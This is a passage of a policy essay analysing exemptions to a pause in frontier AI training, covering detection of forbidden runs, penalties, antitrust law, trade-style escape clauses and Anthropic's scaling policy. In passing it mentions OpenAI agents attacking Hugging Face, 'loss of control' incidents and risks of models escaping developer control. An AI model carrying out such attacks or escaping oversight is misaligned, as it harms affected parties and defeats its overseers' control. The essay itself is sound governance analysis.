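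Small firms are usually exempted because of the fixed cost of compliance, which Sacks objects to. That is a good reason to spare them paperwork, but it is weaker for a pause because stopping training requires little legal work. There are better reasons to exempt them from a pause. Few small firms can afford a frontier training run, inspectors can watch five companies more closely than 5,000, and a pause that bound everyone would keep the current leaders ahead.

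Revenue, however, is a poor measure of what a company can train. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. A company like that could pay for a very large training run while staying far below a $500 million revenue threshold. A rule based on the previous year's revenue also lags behind growth. If a developer's revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027, the developer would still count as small until January 2028.

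A well-funded newcomer can catch up within a typical political timetable. Nineteen months after Musk announced xAI, the company released Grok 3, which it presented as a rival to the best models of the time. A newcomer can now start from an open-weight model that is about four months behind the frontier and improve it with reinforcement learning. The newcomer would still need large pretraining runs to move far beyond the leaders.

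Evidence from other kinds of regulation suggests that some firms would arrange to stay below a pause's threshold. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found an unusual number of firms just below that size and estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Some of these firms may have under-reported their headcount. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French Companies Under-Report Their Workforce at 49 Employees to Get Around the Law?*, found much less bunching just below 50 employees when they used headcounts that the firms had not calculated themselves.

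Firms also split up to stay below thresholds. Japan's value-added tax, introduced in 1989, gave favourable treatment to companies with sales below 500 million yen. Onji (2009), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, found companies clustering below that threshold and evidence that large firms had separately incorporated parts of their business to qualify. Counting affiliates together, as California does, blocks the simplest version of this. It wouldn't necessarily catch a laboratory that a large company funds and supplies with chips but doesn't control.

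AI companies could stay below a revenue threshold more easily than most companies, because they can postpone revenue. A developer could give its model away to win users, or let a partner sell it and collect the money. If the aim is to stop dangerous training, a threshold based on the size of the training run, or on how many chips a company controls, would be harder to avoid. It would also exempt nearly all small firms without a specific exemption for them.

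### Government and military programmes

Governments often exempt their armed forces from technology rules. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Supporters of a military exemption from a pause can argue that a government has to protect its people whether or not its adversaries keep their promises. Models that find software flaws can be used to defend power grids as well as attack them, and a country that stopped developing them might not know what its adversaries' models could do. Supporters can also argue that governments, which would write and enforce the pause, may refuse to bind their own armies. Stopping everyone else might then require an exemption for a secure programme controlled by a few officials.

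A military exemption is difficult mainly because the companies subject to the pause would also do the military work. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a military contract permitted a frontier training run, the contractor's engineers would learn from it and its data centres would stay in use. The company could then restart commercial training with better methods than a rival without a contract. Every company would therefore want a contract, and the pause could end up restricting only companies with weak ties to the military.

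Secrecy makes this worse because a foreign government can't tell whether a classified training run is defensive, small or even real. It has to plan for the worst and will probably demand the same exemption. If two countries each exempted their military programmes, the race would move into the programmes that outsiders can see least.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no exemption for weapons but lets governments keep germs and toxins for protective and other peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation. So a treaty can fail even without a military exemption. But the programme breached the convention, which gave other governments grounds to object when defectors revealed it. Under a broad military exemption, the same programme would have been legal.

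A narrower exemption would meet part of the defence argument. Armed forces could use existing models and adapt them for particular tasks, but not train a more capable general model. If they needed a new one, the rules of the pause could bar the contractor from using the model or its training methods commercially until the pause ended. Officials could enforce the ban on the model much more easily than the ban on the methods, which the contractor's engineers would already know.

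### Foreign developers

A national law can't stop training in another country, and an open-weight model trained abroad is available to everyone. Berkowitz reports that Amodei accepted in September that pacing by democracies alone "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed down by more than that lead.

The size of the lead therefore limits how much American companies can delay their progress and still stay ahead, whether they stop or only slow down. If they stopped completely, a Chinese rival nine months behind would catch up in nine months. If they trained at half speed, the rival would need 18 months, but by then the American companies would have delayed their progress by the same nine months. By Amodei's estimate of the lead, the United States could not gain the extra year or two he wants for safety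 research and stay ahead unless it also slowed China down.

Amodei wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. He also outlined several agreements with authoritarian governments, according to the Los Angeles Times. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreements to test models before release and to limit how fast AI can improve itself would be harder, and a full pause would be the hardest. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compared such a limit to Cold War caps on missiles.

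Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating with China, as a sign of seriousness. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will require slowing down for many years, longer than any American lead could last. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Pausing first would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree, but it might also make China believe an offer it would otherwise dismiss.

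thezvi, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, doubts above all that China would go on to "push the frontier a lot" after catching up. A follower can copy methods that others have shown to work and train on the leader's outputs, but neither helps once it is in front. The measured gaps show how quickly developers follow, and they can't settle how quickly a follower would lead. If thezvi is right, a pause limited to American companies could last longer than the six to 12 months suggests, because Chinese progress would slow near the point where the Americans had stopped.

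### One permitted developer

Another approach is to allow only one developer, owned jointly by the participating countries. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The consortium's member states would enforce a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else, though companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The consortium would put safety first, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits fairly among its members. The paper does not address whether governments would agree to this or what laws they would need to enforce it.

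Like any single exempt developer, the consortium would have no competitor pushing it to cut corners, and safety researchers would still have strong new models to study. Exempting a consortium rather than one private company also weakens the temptation to defect, because the benefits are shared. In the five-company model with one exemption, the exempt company receives 8 and the others 2 each, for a total of 16. Shared equally, that would give each company 3.2. A company that broke away would still receive 6 until the others responded, assuming it lost its share at once, so the critical discount factor would fall from 0.667 to 0.467, closer to the 0.375 of a universal pause.

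Members of a consortium would share its benefits equally only if they controlled it equally, and the countries with the most chips and researchers would probably demand more control. Aidan Gomez of Cohere has already objected to a few laboratories in one country setting limits for everybody. One institution with the only advanced AI in the world would concentrate power much further. Whoever captured it would face no competitor, and no independent laboratory would be there to catch its mistakes. A thief would need to break into only one place, although the members could afford to guard it very well.

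Countries could also use the consortium to prepare for leaving it. The researchers they sent would learn the most advanced methods, and a government that later recalled them could restart its own programme from close to the frontier. Under a pause without a consortium, researchers would not gain this knowledge.

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. The leading AI companies and their governments would face the same argument over who gives up a lead first. They would also have to stop every developer outside the consortium, which would require a moratorium at least as strict as the one the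 consortium is meant to make tolerable.

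## Can a breach be detected and punished?

Even a moratorium that every government joined would need inspectors who could find forbidden training runs, and penalties large enough to deter companies. Exemptions make the inspectors' job harder because finding a large run no longer proves a breach. To tell whether the run is exempt, inspectors also have to learn what the company is training and why.

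### Telling exempt runs from forbidden ones

Suppose companies are carrying out 22 large runs, of which 20 are exempt and two are forbidden. An inspector examines them all, with a 90% chance of flagging each forbidden run and a 10% chance of flagging each exempt one. On average, the inspector flags 1.8 forbidden runs and two exempt ones, so 47% of the flagged runs are breaches. If officials had exempted 100 runs instead of 20, the inspector would flag ten of them on average, and only 15% of the flagged runs would be breaches.

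| Exempt runs | Forbidden runs flagged (of 2) | Exempt runs flagged | Flagged runs that are breaches | Share after a second inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2 | 47% | 89% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% | 62% |

No regulator could fairly fine a company on evidence that is wrong more often than it is right. The last column shows the results when a second, equally accurate inspector re-examines the flagged runs and confirms the suspicion. This makes the evidence much more reliable, but only if the two inspectors make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same company documents, the second may repeat the first one's errors. Requiring two flags also reduces the share of forbidden runs caught from 90% to 81%.

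To get back to 47% with 100 exempt runs, a single inspection would have to wrongly flag only 2% of them. Even if no one is fined, each false flag gives a company an excuse to leave if the pause has an escape clause.

### What could supply the evidence

A data centre's electricity use can show that it is training an AI model. During a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle repeats about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated the power drawn by data centres and wrote a program to track this cycle as it speeds up and slows down. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the program detected at least 96% of training runs. It gave false alarms for 1% of the data centres that were answering users' queries instead. The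 meter needed to take only two readings a second and could sit outside the operator's control.

Each observation lasted five minutes, so if an inspector treated every one separately, a 1% error rate would produce about three false alarms a day at a data centre that was training nothing. The inspector would have to combine many observations. Kimpson and colleagues also had no measurements from a real data centre. Their program detects a regular cycle, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle would trigger it, as would an exempt training run. The meter could therefore replace most of an inspector's work under a universal pause, but much less of it under one with exemptions.

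Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach on a real chip. He recorded the current the chip drew while idle and while answering queries, then had a program flag anything that differed from those recordings. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The approach depends on thorough recordings. When they left out idle time, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle.

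This test involved one chip and a very small model. At the same false-alarm rate, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so they would have to check a sample of chips or combine the readings. Exemptions cause a more basic problem, because the method treats training as out of place. If a company were allowed to do some training, inspectors would need other evidence to tell permitted runs from prohibited ones.

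A company's computing records could show which jobs ran on which chips and for how long. Inspectors could then ask whether the stated purpose of those jobs makes sense. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing power on weather simulations. It also proposes searching for undeclared groups of chips and visiting data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms.

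*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious. It warns that inspectors may struggle to tell training from inference where a government controls the data centre, and that several proposed methods suit only current ways of building language models. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors would also have to watch smaller sites. The paper discusses only briefly how to verify that a developer is following its safety case, a structured argument that its system is safe. Inspectors would need to check this if companies could earn an exemption by adopting safeguards.

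Employees can report things that meters can't measure, such as the purpose of a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that whistleblower programmes could work even if development were spread over many small sites. Under a universal pause, any engineer who saw a large run would know that the company was breaking the rules. If the company had an exemption, the engineer would need to know its terms and whether the run met them.

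Employees also have to believe they won't be fired for speaking up. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outside evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi takes no position on whether the firings were justified but thinks they could discourage others from sharing information. A pause would need a channel through which employees could legally report breaches to inspectors who were allowed to see trade secrets.

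### How much access evaluators have been given

Embedded evaluators could learn what a training run is for without waiting for a whistleblower. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised them nearly the same access as employees, but only Anthropic has come close to providing it.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes their access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic may remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Evaluators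 at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

However, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should embed in a laboratory they have other significant business with. Accenture may do careful work, but in a pause its reports would have to convince Anthropic's rivals, who would know about the relationship.

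OpenAI has given outsiders less access, for shorter periods. The three researchers who investigated its agents' attack on Hugging Face initially had two days on site, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. In a pilot that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. OpenAI had both researchers escorted on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

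On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of these agreements with the other arrangements.

| Evaluator | Size or length | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's own risk teams can | Its own assessments, with limited redactions |
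| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | One researcher each, three weeks | Monitoring code, documents and some staff | A broad summary; it could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models and training data, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
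| METR at OpenAI, autumn agreement | Not announced | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not announced |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models and OpenAI's tests of their alignment | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Goodfire will study how models work internally and help monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi compares this to contract work. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible outsiders, but he points out that these are short pilots and that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI describes the pilots as a first phase and, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

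The limits have an understandable commercial reason. CNA notes that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to a competitor, and thezvi accepts that even a company with nothing to hide has intellectual property to protect. The worry would be greater in a pause with exemptions, because evaluators would see the exempt company's newest methods while its rivals were stuck with old ones.

METR's team at Anthropic can assess the company's safety practices, so it could in principle report whether Anthropic had kept to its 14-day wait. The OpenAI agreements would help much less in policing a pause. Examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in depth may reveal a lot about that run, but an inspector looking for forbidden runs needs a complete list of runs and the freedom to choose which to examine.

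### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty deters a company when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from a breach. If a company has a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than twice the gain. Detection here means both catching the company and proving the case, because suspicion doesn't deter a company if it never leads to a penalty.

In the five-company model, Cedar gains 3 in the first period by breaking a universal pause. If inspectors catch 90% of breaches, a penalty above 3.3 deters it even without the threat that the pause will collapse. If Birch is exempt, Cedar's gain rises to 4. Suppose the inspectors also have trouble telling exempt runs from forbidden ones, and so can prove only 60% of breaches. The penalty would then have to exceed 6.7, twice as much as before. Slow detection raises the required penalty further because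 it gives Cedar more periods to profit.

The European Union's AI Act doesn't forbid frontier training, but it provides a current example of a large fine. A provider of general-purpose AI models that breaks the Act's rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Three per cent is about 1.6 weeks of revenue, so with a 60% chance of having to pay, the expected cost is less than one week's revenue. A forbidden training run that put a company months ahead of its rivals would probably be worth far more.

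The fine is also based on revenue from the previous financial year, so if a company's revenue has since tripled, the maximum fine equals only about half a week of its current revenue.

A regulator could raise the fine, but only up to what the company can pay. Even a ruinous fine might not deter a company that expected to win the race. The regulator could instead remove part of the gain by making the company delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set a precedent in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. But deleting a frontier model would not erase what the engineers learned by training it. Barring the company from large training runs for some time after the others resumed would take back more of its lead.

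Lawsuits could add to the penalty for a breach. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with AI legislation, according to thezvi. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. However, liability usually depends on harm, and a secret training run could wreck a pause without directly hurting anyone.

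### Who could order a company to stop?

American lawmakers and Anthropic have proposed three plans that concern the government's power to stop a dangerous model. None was written to enforce a pause, but they show how much power their drafters are willing to give the government.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill, would require risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", which suggests that the bill's strongest powers would come late. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and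 thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the negotiators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

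Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft bill with a much more precise test. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

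| Plan | Who could act | Level of harm | What they could stop | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The government, with licensed private verifiers | An imminent catastrophe, as Fathom's criticism implies | Unclear from Fathom's statement | Verifiers can lose their licences |
| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in federal court | Models judged unsafe | Release | Not public in mid-September |
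| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Release or use | None in CNA's account |

Cedar's secret training run would probably escape both the Senate draft and Anthropic's. The Senate negotiators were discussing a power over releases, and Cedar has released nothing. Anthropic's draft also covers use, but a judge would need evidence of an imminent disaster, and a half-trained model might not pose that threat. To enforce a pause, the law would have to let officials act on a breach without first proving that the model was dangerous. Amodei's November plan comes closer because it covers training as well as deployment.

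Anthropic's draft would also forbid any other federal department or official to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. The company has an interest in this, since the government made it suspend its newest models in June. But a good argument for having one office and one judge decide is that a company with friends elsewhere in government would find it harder to get a rival shut down. The drawback is that officials would have to win in court before they could stop anything. CNA reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

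Inspections would also have to be more frequent. An early draft of the House legislation called for an audit every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That may be enough for reviewing safety plans, but a company could start and finish a forbidden training run between two audits.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

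Without a law, companies would have to police their own agreement, and American competition law makes that difficult. The Supreme Court interprets Section 1 of the Sherman Act as forbidding agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts assess most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat some kinds as illegal per se, without examining their effects, including price fixing and bare agreements between rivals to restrict output.

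A promise to train fewer or weaker models could count as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that if a court classified it that way, a safety justification would be unlikely to make it lawful. The firm thinks a court would treat companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own development schedule.

The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defense, holding that a group can't justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. Supporters of an AI pause argue similarly that competition pushes companies to train dangerous models too soon. They could answer that a short pause to build better monitors would improve the products that companies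 later compete to sell, but no court has ruled on such an agreement.

If the agreement is illegal, Aspen will probably get no help from a court when Cedar breaks it. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions, even though he claimed the sale was part of a scheme to keep other onions off the market, because the sale was a lawful bargain in itself. But the Court distinguished this from cases in which a judgment would enforce the very conduct that the Sherman Act forbids. Aspen would need that kind of judgment to stop Cedar from training or to make it pay damages for having trained.

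Suing could also create legal risks for Aspen, because it would have to describe the agreement in public, and customers harmed by an illegal agreement can claim three times their losses. The Justice Department's leniency policy can protect the first company to confess to a cartel from criminal prosecution, so Cedar might gain from reporting the pause as well as from breaking it.

### What companies may do together already

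The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research or production ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses instead of triple damages. But the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction protects trade secrets. The Act could therefore give Aspen and Birch some protection if they jointly built a tool for monitoring AI agents, but it probably wouldn't cover a promise to stop training their own models.

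The companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which they would describe their plan and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge it. A favourable letter can reassure companies and may influence a court. But it can't create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed, and customers and state governments could still sue, according to an analysis published by Mondaq.

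The same analysis suggests a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity as a model. It reassured companies that they could share technical information about threats, such as the signs of a particular attack. AI companies could share information about weaknesses in their models on a similar basis, but an agreement on how quickly to develop or release models is much closer to what competition law restricts.

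### Should Congress grant an antitrust exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." His worry resembles Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture.

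Two antitrust officials from the Biden administration also see no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, argued that existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a specific concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) go further and call the companies' request "a ruse".

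Congress had considered a narrower exemption for AI companies before this dispute began. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lawmakers often attach other measures to that bill because Congress regards it as one it must pass.

The best argument for an exemption is that a promise can't bind competitors if no court will enforce it. A company that would stop training only if its rivals did needs their commitment, even if Kanter is right that a company can make a safe product alone. An exemption could let companies put the pause in an enforceable contract that allows inspections and sets damages for a breach. It could also protect them from private lawsuits, which a letter from the Justice Department can't do.

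Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another worried that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. But one contributor wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination, and another conceded that fear of the law could deter useful cooperation.

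The two sides are partly talking about different agreements. The officials' assurances are convincing for companies that want to share threat information or test models together, but much less so for a joint halt in training, which would need either an exemption or a law that ordered the halt directly. A law would be better if Congress could pass one, because it could give inspectors a right of entry and set penalties that didn't depend on one company suing another. An exemption alone would do neither and, unless Congress attached conditions, would also let the largest companies decide who could keep training, with little say for smaller developers such as Cohere.

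## When does an exemption help a pause hold?

A permanent exemption usually makes the other companies less willing to comply, but a pause with no exemptions may also fail. A company that has spent a year preparing a training run may refuse to join a pause that begins the week before the run. A company that does join may later come under unforeseen pressure, such as a foreign rival's breakthrough, and break the pause because it has no permitted way to train for a few months. An exemption could keep both companies in the agreement.

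### Paying to leave for a while

Governments have the same problem when they promise one another low tariffs. Almost all trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a country raise a tariff temporarily without violating or ending the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked when governments would want such a clause and what a country should have to give up to use it.

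In their model, two countries face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over tariffs. Industry pressure for protection changes unpredictably in each country from one period to the next, and neither government can see how much pressure the other is under. A government can keep its tariffs low, break the agreement, or raise its tariffs for one period and accept a penalty that both countries fixed in advance. If it accepts the penalty, it returns to the agreement in the next period. The other government doesn't retaliate, because it may want to use the same option one day.

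The same idea applies to the five AI companies. Suppose all five are pausing and each has a discount factor of 0.6. As in the earlier model, a company receives 5 per period while the pause lasts, 8 in the period when it breaks the pause, and 0 afterwards. A company that always complies expects a discounted total of 5/(1 − 0.6), or 12.5, which is more than 8, so it has no reason to break the pause.

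Then a rare shock raises Cedar's payoff from training in this period from 8 to 14. Cedar expects no more shocks of this kind. Since 14 is more than 12.5, it breaks the pause, which then collapses.

Suppose the agreement lets a company train for one period if it pays a fee. The pause then continues, and from the next period onwards it is worth 0.6 × 12.5 = 7.5 to the company that paid. In an ordinary period, a company that uses the clause gets 8 + 7.5 = 15.5, minus the fee. That beats the 12.5 from keeping to the pause only if the fee is below 3. In the shock, Cedar gets 14 + 7.5 = 21.5, minus the fee, which beats the 14 from breaking the pause if the fee is below 7.5.

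| Fee | Ordinary period: comply | Ordinary period: pay and train | Shock: comply | Shock: pay and train | Shock: break the pause | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 14 | Trains even without a shock |
| 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 14 | Trains only in the shock, then pauses again |
| 8 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14 | Breaks the pause in the shock |

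The pause holds only if the fee is between 3 and 7.5. With a fee of 2, every company has the same reason to pay and train, and has it again in the next period. If all five did so, each would receive nothing from the pause and still owe 2, so they would be better off without the agreement. With a fee of 8, Cedar finds it cheaper to break the pause than to pay, so the clause has no effect.

The other four companies also gain from the clause, even if they receive none of the fee. Each receives 2 in the period when Cedar trains. If Cedar has broken the pause, they get nothing after that, but if it has paid the fee, the pause resumes and is worth another 7.5 to each of them. However, if they can see that Cedar is about to train, each would gain 4 instead of 3 by training at the same time, so the fee has to be above 4 to deter them.

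A fee also reduces the need to investigate hardship. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which only each government knows how much political pressure it faces. An AI company could likewise claim an emergency that outsiders couldn't confirm. But with a fee of 5, a company would lose by inventing an emergency, because it would pay 5 to gain 3.

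No one has to force the company to pay, either. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a country pays to stay in good standing, and the international institution only has to tell the other countries whether it has paid. This would help AI companies, because an American court might refuse to enforce their agreement.

### Where the fee stops working

The fee has to be due soon. At a discount factor of 0.6 per quarter, a fee of about 39 due in a year would deter a company only as much as a fee of 5 today. A promise to make up for the extra training by pausing longer at the end would therefore do little to deter a company this impatient.

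Patience also determines how high a fee a company will pay. As the discount factor falls, the company places less value on the pause and on its own good standing. At a discount factor of 0.375, the highest fee it would pay has dropped to 3, also the lowest fee that prevents everyday use. At lower discount factors, no fee works. Rosendorff and Milner argue that cooperation is possible at any discount factor if the cost of escape is low enough, but they count a period in which a country pays and escapes as cooperation. With these payoffs, very impatient AI companies would count as cooperating while paying the fee and training in every period.

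Permanently exempting Birch would also leave no workable fee at a discount factor of 0.6. Each remaining member would receive 2 from the pause and 6 from a breach, so the fee would have to be above 4 to prevent everyday use. But a member would pay at most 3 to preserve a pause that gives it so little.

Even a well-chosen fee allows some training. If each of the five companies independently has a 5% chance of a shock in any quarter, at least one will be training in about 23% of quarters. Shocks in AI may also hit every company at once, as a Chinese breakthrough would. Rosendorff and Milner assume that shocks in the two countries are independent, though they say correlated shocks would not change their main result. Correlated shocks could do more harm in an AI pause, because five companies that all paid to train in the same quarter would together advance the frontier.

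The most important difference is that a government can lower a tariff again, while a company that has trained a new model keeps it. Cedar's rivals might keep losing customers to that model for years. A fee equal to Cedar's gain in one quarter would not cover those losses, and Cedar might refuse to pay a higher one. So an escape clause suits a short run at or below the existing frontier much better than a run that would produce the world's best model.

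There is some evidence that countries use escape clauses more when the penalty for using them is smaller. A country that used the main escape clause in GATT, the post-war trade agreement, had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Under the American version of that clause, industries brought 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, and 13 of those industries won protection. Anti-dumping rules, which let a country tax imports sold at less than fair value, require no compensation. When Rosendorff and Milner wrote, countries had invoked these rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. That total is worldwide and the escape clause figures are only for the United States, so they aren't directly comparable, but the difference is in the direction the model predicts.

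### Bringing a company in

Suppose Dogwood has a half-finished run worth 14 to it when the others propose the pause. It would rather finish the run than join at once, which it expects to be worth 12.5. If it may finish the run for a fee of 5 and then join, it expects 16.5. The exemption gets Dogwood to join because the other four can't sustain a pause without it at a discount factor of 0.6. If they were patient enough to do so, Dogwood would do better by staying outside, even if offered a temporary exemption.

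An escape clause can also make the first negotiation easier. Rosendorff and Milner cite the political scientist James Fearon, who pointed out that governments bargain harder over an agreement they expect to last, because they will live with its terms for a long time. A party that can pay to leave for a while has less to fear from terms that turn out badly. AI companies that couldn't agree on a limit might agree on one with a fee for exceeding it, though they might spend the same effort arguing over the fee.

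### Clauses that a rival can trigger

AI companies have already written escape clauses into their safety policies, but the trigger is rivals' conduct rather than a shock to the company itself. Anthropic's earlier policy set out the safeguards the company would need at each level of capability. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

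Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which at that time meant models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promised to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
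- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic would release Anthropic from both promises, because it would have neither a clear lead nor competitors who were all being careful. The leading companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom be far enough ahead for the promise about its lead to apply.

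Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, kept both promises and explained why. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the chance to do safety research on the newest models. It added that this had not happened yet. In February, an Anthropic executive had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

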